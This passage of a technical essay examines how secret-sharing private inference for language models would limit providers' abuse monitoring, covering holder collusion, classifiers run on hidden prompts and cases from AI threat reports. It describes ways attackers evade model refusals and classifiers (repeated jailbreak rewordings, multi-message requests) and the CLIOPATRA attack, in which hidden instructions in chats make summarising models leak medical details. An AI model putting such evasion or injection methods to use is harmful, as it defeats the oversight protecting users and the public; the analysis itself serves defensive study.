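Raising T from 2 to 3 requires two more holders. It cuts the risk from independent failures to a sixth, but barely changes the total risk once the holders share a common cause of failure. The service would also be down for about 50 hours a month instead of 36. Adding two spare holders without raising T almost eliminates the outages, but it triples the risk from independent failures because the attacker has more targets and still needs only three. A hospital choosing between these groups would probably gain more from holders with different software, owners and courts than from additional holders.

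A break in TLS could also expose the shares sent to every holder, because TLS protects them all in transit. Faisal reports that the US National Security Agency warned on December 2, 2026 that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. The agency also says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

### False shares and slow intrusions

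Verifiable secret sharing lets each holder check its share without learning the secret. In Paul Feldman's 1987 version, the user's computer publishes the polynomial's coefficients in disguised form. For the earlier example, 42 + 15x + 8x² modulo 97, it could publish 16⁴², 16¹⁵ and 16⁸ modulo 389, which are 25, 278 and 13. Holder 2, whose share is 7, calculates 16⁷ and 25 × 278² × 13⁴, and both are 171 modulo 389. They match because multiplying powers of 16 adds their exponents, and 42 + 2·15 + 4·8 is 7 modulo 97. A false share of 8 would fail the check because 16⁸ is 13, not 171.

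With much larger numbers, it is impractical to work back from the published value to the secret, as from 25 to 42, but a token has only about 100,000 possible values, so anyone could try them all and read the prompt. Torben Pedersen's later version adds a second random number to each published value, which hides the secret even from someone with unlimited computing power.

These checks would help the hospital identify which of its three holders had returned a false share of the prompt. Checking the model's answer would require further proofs for each multiplication. None of this prevents collusion, because colluders use genuine shares. The checks can even help colluders, since a buyer can verify a share before paying for it.

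Another defence is to replace the shares regularly. *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposes a scheme in which an intruder has to break into enough holders within one period, such as a day or a week, because old shares can't be combined with new ones to recover the secret. To refresh the shares in the example, the holders can add a random polynomial whose value at 0 is 0, such as 20x + 5x². The first three shares change from 65, 7 and 62 to 90, 67 and 70, and the secret is still 3·90 − 3·67 + 70 = 139, or 42 modulo 97. An intruder who combines the old shares 65 and 7 with the new share 70 gets 50 instead. In practice, every holder contributes one such polynomial, so none of them knows the sum.

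Refreshing the shares of a prompt does little if the holders delete them after answering it. It matters more for saved conversations and model weights held as shares, which may be kept for months. With the simplest method, each refresh of a 70-billion-parameter model at eight bytes per share would require each of five holders to send a total of 2.2 terabytes to the other four. Holders must also delete their old shares, and refreshing can't protect a model that somebody has already rebuilt.

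### Catching holders who pool their shares

Holders might openly agree to rebuild a prompt to investigate misuse, but they could also rebuild one secretly. *Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) points out that the person who split the secret normally can't tell when this happens, let alone prove it. Signing each share doesn't help, because a dishonest holder can remove the signature before passing the share on. The holders can also run a secure computation on their shares to search a prompt for, say, a patient's name, without any of them seeing the rest of the text.

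Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, in *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications*, tried to make selling shares risky. They imagine a buyer who offers each server $100 for a disguised version of its share and provides a program that rebuilds the secret from enough of them. With ordinary Shamir sharing, the secret's owner cannot prove that a server sold its share, because the owner knows all the shares and could have faked the evidence. In their scheme, one part of each share lets the owner trace who sold it, and another part is known only to the server holding it, so the owner cannot frame that server. A judge can then check the evidence.

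Tracing works only if the owner obtains both the buyer's program and the disguised shares. The scheme also needs at least four shares to rebuild the secret, so the hospital's three holders are too few. Tracing cannot catch holders who meet privately with enough shares to rebuild the secret, because they don't need a buyer's program.

Running a model on shares creates another difficulty, because a holder could sell its shares of the model's intermediate results instead of its share of the prompt. Those shares therefore have to be traceable too. Goyal and colleagues extended their method to cover them, but the guaranteed chance of identifying a seller falls roughly in proportion to the number of operations. A language model performs billions of operations per token, so the guarantee would be almost meaningless, although the actual chance might be higher. *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited*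 (Goyal, Jain and Partap, 2025) later showed that buyers can easily build programs that defeat the tracing guarantees of all earlier schemes, and it gives new constructions that meet a stronger definition of traceability.

Dziembowski and colleagues instead encourage colluders to betray each other. Rebuilding the secret in their scheme requires a huge number of calculations that one computer can do quickly but a group cannot feasibly do on shares. At least one colluder therefore ends up with evidence that can get the others punished. The scheme suits a sealed bid that the holders will open later, but it seems a poor fit for language models, which require holders to compute on the shares constantly. A single intruder who controls enough holders has nobody to betray, so the scheme offers no protection against that kind of attack.

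A reward for informers can work without any assumption about how the holders collude. *Disincentivize Collusion in Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Gong, Kate and colleagues, 2025) first considers a rule that rewards the first holder to prove knowledge of the secret and fines all the others. Under this rule, with five holders and T = 2, two malicious holders and a third who joins them for the reward could get the two innocent holders fined.

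To avoid this, Gong and colleagues restrict which groups can rebuild the secret. In one example, seven holders form seven permitted groups of three, and each pair belongs to exactly one group. If two members of a group report collusion, the third can therefore be identified. However, three absences can block every group, whereas it would take five if any three of the seven holders could rebuild the secret. The deterrent in this example also works only if every holder acts in its own financial interest.

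Fines have to outweigh the profit from colluding. In *When One Leak Pays Forever*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum fine for groups that jointly hold a decryption key. If a leak is worth v in every period, forever, the fine must be at least v/(1 − δ), where δ is the value today of a dollar received one period later. At δ = 0.99, the minimum is 100v. If every period has its own key and old leaks cannot decrypt new data, a fine of v is enough.

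By the same reasoning, deterring holders from selling a model's weights requires a much larger fine than deterring them from selling one prompt. Each prompt uses new random numbers, so pooled shares expose only that prompt, while a stolen model remains useful for as long as people want to run it. Lin and colleagues also assume that a leak becomes public and ends the colluders' role. But holders who secretly pool their shares to read prompts can keep doing so. If investigators catch only one case in twenty, the fine must be twenty times as large to have the same effect.

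## What can the provider no longer detect from its own logs?

Suppose the holders keep their promise never to pool their shares. The hospital's AI provider is one of three holders with T = 1, and it logs everything it receives for 30 days. Its log contains one share of every token, along with the metadata, including the number of tokens in each prompt and answer. No program the provider runs on this log can distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one with the same metadata.

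### Why a better classifier cannot help

Call the prompt X, the provider's shares S and the metadata M. A detector is any rule that looks at S and M and raises a flag with some probability d(S, M). For a particular prompt x with metadata m, the chance of a flag is an average over all the shares that the provider might have received:

P(flag | x, m) = Σₛ d(s, m) · P(s | x, m).

By Shamir's theorem, up to T shares are independent of the prompt once its length is fixed, and the length is part of M. So P(s | x, m) is equal to P(s | m), and

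P(flag | x, m) = Σₛ d(s, m) · P(s | m).

The right-hand side no longer contains x, so two prompts with the same metadata are equally likely to be flagged, even if one asks for a cake recipe and the other for help with an attack.

A simple detector might flag any share above 100,000 when the prime is 131,071. It would have flagged holder 1's share of "!" in the earlier example, which was 104,518. But the user's software draws a new random number every time, so the next share of "!", or of any other token, will exceed 100,000 with probability 31,070/131,071, or about 24%.

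A neural network is also a rule for turning S and M into a flag, so the formula applies to it however many parameters it has. Training it on confirmed cases of misuse would not help, because the shares in those cases are random numbers with no pattern to learn. A longer log would not help either, because every prompt has its own random numbers, so the shares of a thousand prompts are as uninformative as the shares of one. The provider's best detector would be just as accurate if the provider replaced every share in its log with a fresh random number.

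A detector can still use the metadata (M), for example by flagging certain networks more often if people who misuse the service tend to connect through them. But the shares (S) add no information about misuse beyond the metadata, so P(misuse | S, M) = P(misuse | M). If one in 10,000 requests with certain metadata is harmful, the probability that any such request is harmful is still one in 10,000 after the provider has studied its shares.

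### What else has to stay hidden

The proof assumes that the provider cannot read the answer, because the answer would usually reveal the question. The holders must therefore send their shares of the answer only to the user's computer. If the provider also makes the app that displays the answer, the app could send the provider a copy.

Each holder can also log the messages it receives from the others during the computation. In Ben-Or and colleagues' procedure, these messages reveal nothing about the prompt to any group of up to T semi-honest holders. FuseFSS has a slightly weaker guarantee, since Ma and colleagues prove only that no feasible computation can distinguish what one holder sees from data simulated without the prompt. Any feasible detector that used one holder's logged messages could therefore do only negligibly better than one that used the metadata alone.

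The provider may still see some content through the tools a model uses. A model acting as an agent can search the web or run commands, and if the provider's server does the searching, it has to read the search terms and can log them. Attackers can avoid this by running their own tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several hacking groups that did so.

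The metadata can also give clues about the content. A refusal is usually short, so an account that gets a long series of very short answers may be testing the model's limits. The user's software can hide these clues by padding prompts and answers, but more effective padding leaves the provider less to monitor.

### What stops working and what survives

The table applies the result to each part of abuse monitoring, assuming the provider has at most T shares and the other holders don't help it.

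| Function | What it normally uses | What remains with T shares and metadata |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and response classifiers | Text and activations | Nothing beyond a metadata detector |
| Comparison across sessions | Text, summaries or classifier scores over time | Patterns in timing, volume and account details |
| Investigation after an incident | Stored prompts and answers | A list of an account's requests, without their content |
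| Human review and appeals | The flagged conversation and its context | Whatever text the user chooses to supply, which the provider may be unable to verify |
| Evidence for authorities | Conversations and account records | Account records only |
| Legally required reports of child abuse images | Hash matching, classifiers and human checks | Only cases that somebody else brings to the provider |
| Training of new classifiers | Confirmed examples of misuse | Artificial examples, and real ones from services that do not hide prompts |
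| Refusals trained into the model | The model's own computation | Works as before, but the provider cannot see the refusals |
| Identity checks, rate limits and bans | Account records | Works as before, but with less evidence to act on |
| Metadata patterns | Network addresses, payments, volume and timing | Works as before, but nobody can check the flags against the text |
| Reports from victims and other outsiders | The report, checked against stored text | The provider still receives reports but often cannot confirm them |

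Comparing sessions matters most when attackers split their work across them. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a cluster of accounts, apparently run by a Russian speaker, that developed Windows malware. According to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors exploiting ChatGPT*, the attackers used temporary email accounts for one-off sessions that each made a small improvement. A provider that can read the sessions can see that they concern the same program, but in a log of shares they would look like several new customers who each tried the service once.

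Investigators also search old logs for things nobody flagged at the time. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found roughly 35 separate biology research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have served harmful purposes. If Anthropic had held only shares of the prompts, it might still have found the accounts, but it could not have told which deserved attention.

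The ability to detect child abuse images is a particularly clear loss. In a review of content moderation under end-to-end encryption, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) note that a service cannot use hash matching directly if it cannot analyse the content. Secret sharing creates the same problem. If a user uploads the same picture twice, the holder receives two unrelated sets of random numbers, and their hashes will not match.

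Since American law doesn't require providers to search for such images, a provider that holds only shares could comply while reporting almost nothing. De Mello Barreto points to WhatsApp, where encryption prevents its owner, Meta, from detecting these images or helping the police investigate afterwards. He expects computing on encrypted data to hide AI conversations from providers in the same way, leaving investigators to obtain them from the user's device. With secret sharing, investigators could instead obtain shares from T + 1 holders.

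The loss of training examples would also affect other services. Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse that it had found through automated safeguards and investigations. It used what it learned to update Claude's classifiers and extend its probes to new warning signs. If attackers moved to a service that hid their prompts, the provider would see fewer of their new methods, and its classifiers for other services would gradually become outdated.

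### Three cases from threat reports

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's biology classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, although similar work can help develop vaccines. The classifier had already blocked every related exchange, but Anthropic investigated further because the text named a military research institute.

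Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models from countries where Anthropic does not offer its service. The platform sent its traffic through American servers, and its developers used accounts from unauthorised resellers. Anthropic might have discovered these facts from metadata, but it needed the text to learn that the work involved a dangerous virus, that a military institute would carry it out, and that the developers were using a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse. If Anthropic had held only shares of the text, the platform would have looked like another reseller evading regional limits.

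Content mattered even more in a case from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026). In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT.

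The status report mentioned a hashtag, which OpenAI's investigators then found on several websites alongside memes attacking Takaichi. Other reports from the same user described a much larger effort involving hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. The user had pasted all these reports into ChatGPT. The metadata would have shown only someone editing text every few weeks, which is common in office work. If the prompts had been secret-shared, the model could still have refused to plan the campaign, but OpenAI would not have known about the request or the campaign.

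In the third case, a studio in China ran a network of more than 20 dating apps that used Claude to impersonate human users. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 fake personas that talked to at least 25,000 real people. The instructions to Claude resembled those of an ordinary role-playing service, and no single exchange showed that the apps were deceiving their customers and charging them for messages.

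The metadata was more useful in this case. The operation sent about 2.36 million messages in those two weeks, and most of its accounts were connected to known proxy networks, which conceal where traffic comes from. Anthropic often disrupts such accounts through general account-abuse checks, so it might have banned many of them without reading a message. But without the messages, it could not have counted the fake profiles, and it would have had much less to tell Apple, Google and the other AI companies whose services the studio was using.

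### The checks that do not need the log

The model can still refuse requests, because refusal is trained into its weights, and the holders compute with the same weights as an ordinary server. It can also direct a user in distress to a crisis hotline, as BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe* reports that ChatGPT does, although nobody at the provider would know about the conversation. But many systems that run on shares approximate parts of the model, so developers would have to test whether it still refuses what it should.

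Refusals are also easier to get around when the provider cannot read the prompts. OpenAI's Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests. If each new wording had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried 20 wordings would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.915²⁰). Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough illustration. An ordinary provider can notice the repeated attempts, close the account, and use the successful wording to improve the model. A provider with only shares might notice an unusual number of short answers, but it would not learn which wording had worked.

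The provider can still ban customers because it controls the accounts. With three holders and T = 1, all three have to take part in the basic multiplication procedure, so the provider can cut off a customer by declining to compute. If there are more holders than the procedure needs, the others could continue without the provider, so they would have to agree to enforce its bans.

But people often find ways around bans. The operator of the biology platform regained access within days and later used subscriptions registered under new identities. A French-speaking hacktivist spent a month using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software, and switched between them so that the traffic blended in with the legitimate owners' traffic. An identity check would have confirmed that the keys belonged to real customers, and a ban would have cut off the victims of the theft.

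Metadata is most useful against large-scale misuse. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to a campaign by the Chinese company Alibaba to copy Claude's abilities by training its own models on Claude's output. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. One pool of accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through home internet lines. Anthropic uses such signs to identify networks of accounts, and it can require suspicious users to verify their identity. It could still do both if prompts were hidden, but it would lose the classifiers that recognise attempts to extract the model's reasoning.

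Smaller operations leave fewer traces in metadata. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that produced social media posts for covert campaigns. The main metadata clue it mentions is the use of VPNs, which hide a user's location but which many people use for ordinary reasons. The stronger evidence was in the conversations, where the users wrote in Simplified Chinese while asking for posts in the voices of Americans, uploaded reports about their work, and generated text that investigators later found on X.

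### Lessons from encrypted messaging

Messaging services such as WhatsApp have dealt with abuse for years without being able to read messages. For *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques*, Pfefferkorn (2022) surveyed 13 people from online services about how they detect abuse. The sample was small and mostly American, but it included WhatsApp, Facebook Messenger and Instagram's messaging service, and together the services had billions of users.

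Respondents considered user reports the most useful method for nine of the 12 kinds of abuse in the survey, including harassment, hate speech and terrorism. Automated content scanning was far ahead only for child abuse images. It tied with user reports for other sexual exploitation of children, such as grooming, and user reports, scanning and metadata all tied for spam. Metadata never ranked first on its own, although it led for detecting bots among the nine services that also scanned content.

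These results suggest that a service can control many kinds of abuse without reading everything. But reporting works in messaging because the recipient can read the message. Someone who receives a threat on WhatsApp can forward it to the company, which then sees the text despite the encryption. Pfefferkorn classifies user reporting as a method that does not depend on access to content, because the company sees a message only when somebody reports it.

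A chatbot conversation has no recipient who could report it. If a fraudster asks a model to write a convincing email, only the fraudster sees the conversation. The victim may receive the email, but it does not show which AI service or account produced it. The people deceived by the dating apps could complain to the app store, but most had no reason to know that Claude was involved. Chatbot providers therefore lose user reporting, the method that messaging services value most, and most of what remains is metadata, which Pfefferkorn's respondents rated less highly.

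Outsiders can sometimes connect an account to abuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) mentions a ChatGPT account registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. The provider could match the two addresses without reading any prompts. Anthropic discovered a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes On Wagner.

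After that tip, Anthropic's investigators could read the account's instructions to insert pro-Russian talking points into radio stories, and they found forged government documents. If Anthropic had held only shares of the prompts, it would have had to decide whether to trust the tip without reading them. Trusting a tip might be reasonable when it comes from experienced investigators, but acting on unverified tips would also let people get a rival's account closed with a false report.

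### Flags that nobody can check

Even a fairly good metadata detector produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts and 100 of them misuse it. A detector that catches half of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 50 misusers and 9,999 other accounts.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Misusing the service | 100 | 50 |
| Using it normally | 999,900 | 9,999 |
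| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,049 |

Only about one in 200 of the metadata detector's flags is correct. An ordinary provider can deal with this by reading the flagged accounts' prompts. If it runs a classifier on those prompts that catches 90% of the misusers and wrongly flags 1% of the others, 45 misusers and about 100 innocent customers remain, few enough for people to review. The metadata detector is useful here because it reduces the number of accounts whose prompts the provider has to check.

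If the prompts are hidden, the provider cannot narrow down the 10,049 flagged accounts any further. Banning them all would cut off almost 10,000 innocent customers to stop 50 misusers, and the 50 misusers it had not flagged would carry on. Appeals would not solve the problem, since misusers and innocent customers could both say they had done nothing wrong. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the detector would have to flag only about 0.005% of innocent accounts, or one in 20,000.

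Milder measures make more sense with such weak evidence, such as asking all flagged customers to verify their identity or limiting how quickly they can send requests. These would inconvenience many innocent people without shutting them out. They would discourage some misusers, but would not stop those with stolen identities or the patience to work slowly.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how common misuse is. If 10,000 of the million accounts misused the service, the same detector would flag 5,000 of them and 9,900 accounts that had not misused it, so about a third of the flags would be right. Metadata can therefore work reasonably well for detecting spam or mass account fraud, but poorly for detecting the rare user who wants help with a weapon.

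### How much would be lost?

In the impact statement of the FuseFSS paper, Ma and colleagues warn that faster private inference "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention that rely on visibility into user queries". As partial remedies, they suggest restricting access to authenticated users, limiting how many requests those users can send, and checking outputs at authorised points where the system intentionally reveals them.

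The provider can verify users and limit their requests without seeing any prompts. Checking answers is harder to combine with full privacy. A hospital could rebuild the answers on a central server and check what its staff receive, but an individual who rebuilds an answer at home would be the only person able to check it. If the provider checked the answers, it would learn much of what the prompts said. Checking answers without the prompts is also less reliable, as Anthropic found when attackers had its model refer to chemicals as food flavorings.

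Ordinary monitoring already misses a lot, so hiding prompts would weaken a system that is imperfect to begin with. In one Anthropic case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude to draft an entire grant application for research on a family of dangerous viruses in about an hour. The classifiers did not block it because the research could be used for good or ill and focused on weakening a virus. Two projects on toxins also went largely unhindered. Anthropic had designed its biology classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and the company concluded that no classifier can reliably identify a user's intentions in such technical fields.

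Anthropic argues that safe access to these abilities requires checking who the user is and retaining some data. It has an interest in defending its data retention policy, but its cases do support both parts of the argument. The cases are not a fair sample of misuse, because Anthropic chose them for being notable and could only choose from misuse it had noticed.

Each provider also sees only part of what an attacker does. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people the company bans increasingly seem to use several models. OpenAI's logs may contain the prompts someone wrote for a video generator, for example, but not the videos that another company's model produced.

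Attackers can also avoid providers by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who runs such a model on their own computer has complete privacy without secret sharing and can retrain the model to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot ban them. According to OpenAI, the Chinese operation that targeted Takaichi relied partly on locally run models such as DeepSeek and Qwen.

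Hiding prompts to a model no more capable than these open models would therefore give attackers little they do not already have. It might help people who lack the hardware or skill to run a model themselves. But the hosted model would still refuse some requests and require an account, so a determined attacker would probably prefer an open one.

The loss would be greater for models more capable than any available to download. Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks using Claude to plan work on a dangerous flu virus. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher's thousands of messages all went to two of the company's weakest, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these two models provided mostly clerical help. If the prompts had been hidden and the holders had not run a classifier on the shares, only the strongest model's trained refusals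 could have kept it from helping the researcher.

The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the hacking abilities of Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up after the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

The cryptography is still too slow for secret sharing to affect abuse monitoring much. The largest model run this way so far has 13 billion parameters, and anyone can already download models that large and run them unobserved. Providers would lose much more of their ability to detect abuse if secret sharing became fast enough for a model like Fable.

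## Can misuse be flagged without revealing the prompt?

A provider with only one share of each token cannot tell a cake recipe from a plan for an attack, but all the holders together can do so without rebuilding the prompt. They already run the language model on their shares, and they can run a misuse classifier the same way. Each holder then has a share of the verdict, which is 1 if the classifier flags the prompt and 0 if it doesn't. If the holders pool only these shares, they learn the verdict and nothing else about the prompt.

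The hospital therefore gets a slightly weaker promise, that up to T holders learn nothing about what a prompt says except the verdict.

### Running a classifier on hidden text

Researchers built such classifiers before chatbots became common. In *Privacy-Preserving Classification of Personal Text Messages with Secure Multi-Party Computation*, Reich, Todoki and colleagues (2019) checked messages for hate speech against women and immigrants. They proved that the application running the check learns only the result, and that the author of a message learns nothing about the classifier beyond that result. The classifiers were small by today's standards. One kind, logistic regression, just adds up weighted evidence from the words.

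Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, applied the idea to a chatbot model with 8 billion parameters. They used homomorphic encryption with a single server, but holders could follow the same steps on shares. The server runs a safety classifier on the encrypted prompt and gets an encrypted verdict g, which here is 1 for a safe prompt and 0 for a harmful one. It then computes

g × answer + (1 − g) × refusal

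and sends the result to the user, who has the only key. A user whose prompt passes gets the answer, and anyone else gets a stock refusal. The server never learns which of the two it sent.

Homomorphic arithmetic of this kind is approximate, so g may come out as 0.01 instead of 0, leaving a faint trace of the blocked answer in the user's numbers. Min and colleagues mask this trace with random noise. In a finite field, holders can compute g as exactly 0 or 1, so no trace remains and the noise isn't needed.

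The encrypted classifiers made the same decision as their ordinary versions on 99.7% of prompts, so hiding the text barely affected accuracy. The main limitation was the accuracy of the classifiers themselves. The table gives averages over six kinds of jailbreak.

| Classifier | What it reads | Successful attacks | Harmless prompts refused | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 11.0% | | |
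| Llama Guard | The prompt | 7.1% | 1.83% | About 150 GB |
| JBShield | The model's activations for the last token | 11.0% | 0.06% | About 5 GB |
| GradSafe | How the model's weights would have to change for it to comply | 10.8% | 0.17% | About 120 GB |

None of the three coped with attacks that spread a harmful request over several messages. They let at least 98.5% of those conversations through.

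The classifiers added no delay, because each one finished on a second graphics processor while the first was still generating the answer. Llama Guard could also share the model's encrypted data, which needed no extra memory but cut the number of requests the system could handle at once from sixteen to eight.

On shares, too, running a classifier should take much less time than generating the answer. Llama Guard needs only one pass, because its verdict depends on whether "safe" or "unsafe" scores higher as its first token. Ma and colleagues needed about 11 seconds to pass 64 tokens through a model of that size, while a 200-token answer would take at least 16 minutes. Llama Guard's instructions would make its input longer, but the classifier would still add only modestly to the total time. A simple probe on the activations would need even less computation, because with public weights the holders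 only have to exchange messages for one comparison.

Small classifiers are practical even where large models are too slow. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) demonstrates a yes-or-no classifier for sensitive text under homomorphic encryption, and gives a slowdown of 10,000 to 100,000 times for full language models under the same encryption.

One option is therefore to hide only the check. *When Safety Checks Become Privacy Risks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this for AI agents that send emails or change files. Before the agent acts, a trusted program on the user's side condenses the request, the proposed action and the history into a list of numbers, encrypts it and sends it to an outside auditor. The auditor's server compares the encrypted list with examples of unsafe actions. With 256 numbers and 16 examples, the comparison took 0.176 seconds. On 1,252 proposed actions, the system had an average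 F1 score of 0.840, where 1 would mean no misses and no false alarms.

The user's own program decrypts the scores and decides whether to go ahead. This works for a hospital worried about its agent sending records to the wrong address. But it would not stop someone who wants to misuse a model, because they could ignore the scores.

### What a verdict gives away

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information about a prompt on average. If the classifier flags one prompt in 1,000, the average is about 0.011 bits, but each flag reveals about 10 bits because it narrows the prompt down to the 0.1% of prompts that the classifier flags. If the classifier looks for signs of drug use, a flag on a named account may be damaging by itself.

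The one-bit limit applies to each verdict, so someone who can change the classifier and rerun it on the same shares can learn much more. The first version might flag the prompt if its first token's ID is above 50,000. Each later version can halve the remaining possibilities, so 17 runs identify one token out of 100,000. A 100-token prompt takes 1,700 runs to reveal, and nobody has to pool any shares of the prompt itself.

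Even if the holders run a classifier only once per prompt, someone could replace a malware classifier with one that detects criticism of a politician. Every user's prompts would then be searched for that criticism, and the program would look the same from outside. The holders therefore need to agree on one classifier, run it once per prompt and delete the shares afterwards.

If every holder has a copy of the classifier, each can check it against the approved version and refuse to run any other. With three holders and T = 1, any one of them can block a change by declining to compute. If the classifier's weights are secret-shared, no holder can inspect them, so the holders would need proof that their shares match a version that outsiders have examined.

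A malicious holder could also falsify a verdict. With additive sharing, it can add 1 to its share and turn a 0 into a 1, which would get an innocent user flagged. Most current systems would not detect this.

### Why summaries leak more

Investigators cannot tell from a bare flag what kind of misuse the classifier detected, so they might want the holders to open a short summary instead. Secure computation hides everything except the output, so it would not protect a patient's diagnosis that appeared in the summary.

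*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) shows how hard it is to make summaries safe. It describes an attack on a local copy of Clio, which Anthropic built to study how people use Claude without exposing individual users. Clio works on readable chats. One model extracts the subject of each chat and leaves out personal details, then a program groups similar chats and discards small groups. A larger model summarises each remaining group, and another model checks the summary for private information.

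The attackers know a person's age, gender and one symptom, and want to learn which disease the person has. They submit chats that mention the same details, so that Clio groups them with the target's chat. If the minimum group size is 50, they submit 49 chats, and the group reaches the minimum only if the target's chat joins it. Instructions hidden in the attackers' chats get the models to keep the details and put the disease in the summary.

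The attack recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, and it was almost always right when it named a disease. The targets were artificial medical chats mixed with real conversations on other subjects. Fewer targets were vulnerable when Clio processed a larger collection, such as 100,000 chats.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and restricted access. In August 2026 it began a pilot that lets outside researchers study Claude's usage through the system, now called Anthropic Insights, and published some of the summaries. Outside auditors could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not cover attackers who insert chats, and they doubt filters will be enough without a formal privacy guarantee.

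Running Clio on shares would not stop this attack, because the attackers need only the published summaries. Holders who want to reveal more than a flag would be safer choosing a label from a short fixed list, such as "malware" or "fraud". With eight categories, a label reveals at most three bits about the prompt.

### Keeping the classifier secret and up to date

An attacker with a copy of the classifier can reword a request in private until it passes. Scheffler and Mayer use the term "server privacy" for keeping such material from users. Secret-sharing the weights among the holders provides this privacy but requires extra communication for every matrix.

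Detailed scores can also expose a classifier. In the system that Luo and colleagues describe, the user's program sees how similar an action is to each of the auditor's examples. A user who submits a list with 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else gets back the first number of every example, and can recover the examples in full with 256 queries, one for each position. Revealing only a yes-or-no verdict makes this much slower, though an attacker still learns from each refusal that a wording failed. The holders could instead flag the prompt to the provider and let the answer through, but then the attacker would receive the harmful answer.

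Keeping the classifier secret is also a problem for honest users, because they cannot check what it looks for. Outside auditors could inspect it and publish a digital fingerprint of the version they approved, but users would then have to trust the auditors.

Updating the classifier is harder, because nothing shows which harmful prompts it missed. Suppose it misses 10 among 10 million prompts. If the holders opened 100 prompts at random, they would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding any of the 10. To have a 50% chance, they would have to open about 670,000 prompts, nearly all of them innocent.

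The holders could instead run an old and a new classifier side by side and reveal only how many prompts they disagree on. A sudden rise might point to a new kind of attack, but it would not show which classifier was right. Developers would still need readable examples from elsewhere. Luo and colleagues also require new validation whenever the examples, the encoding or the threshold changes, because the same score may mean something different in the new version.

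### How many flags would be wrong?

Suppose a service receives 10 million prompts, 100 of which are harmful. The classifier catches 90% of the harmful prompts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

| | Prompts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 90 |
| Harmless | 9,999,900 | About 10,000 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | About 10,090 |

Fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct, so if every flag revealed the prompt, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless prompts to find 90 harmful ones. The assumed error rate is realistic for a good classifier, since Anthropic's system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real traffic. Llama Guard's rate of 1.83% would produce about 183,000 false flags, but it comes from a test in which more than half the harmless prompts were from a collection designed to provoke false flags.

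Requiring several flags from the same account helps a great deal if the errors are independent. For a harmless account that sends 100 prompts, the chance of five or more false flags is

Σₖ₌₅¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.001ᵏ · 0.999¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.00000007,

or about 1 in 14 million. Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 100. If the 10 million prompts come from 100,000 such accounts, there is less than a 1% chance that even one innocent account reaches five flags.

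But the errors are not independent. A security researcher asks about malware every day, and a toxicologist asks about poisons. Suppose 1% of accounts belong to people like this, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their prompts and none of anyone else's. The overall false alarm rate is still 0.1%, but each of these 1,000 accounts has about a 98% chance of collecting five flags, so the rule would expose roughly 980 innocent users.

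The rule also misses some misuse. Someone who sends ten harmful prompts will almost certainly reach five flags, while someone who sends exactly five has a 59% chance. A single harmful prompt can't trigger the rule, even if it asks for something catastrophic. An attacker can also spread requests over many accounts. Holders could set a lower limit for the most dangerous subjects, but that would expose more innocent specialists.

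### Releasing a key one flag at a time

Secret sharing can enforce the rule that the provider reads nothing before the fifth flag, rather than leaving it to the provider's promise. The user's software creates a key for the account and encrypts a copy of every prompt with it. It splits the key using a polynomial unrelated to those that split the prompts, and attaches a different share of the key to each prompt. The holders keep these attached shares hidden from the provider. After the classifier runs, they multiply the attached share by the verdict and reveal the product, which is the share if the prompt was flagged and 0 if it wasn't.

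With a limit of three flags, the software could use the earlier polynomial 42 + 15x + 8x², with 42 as the key. The first two flags release the shares 65 and 7, which reveal nothing about the key. The third releases 62, and the three shares together determine the key. A limit of five flags needs a polynomial of degree 4.

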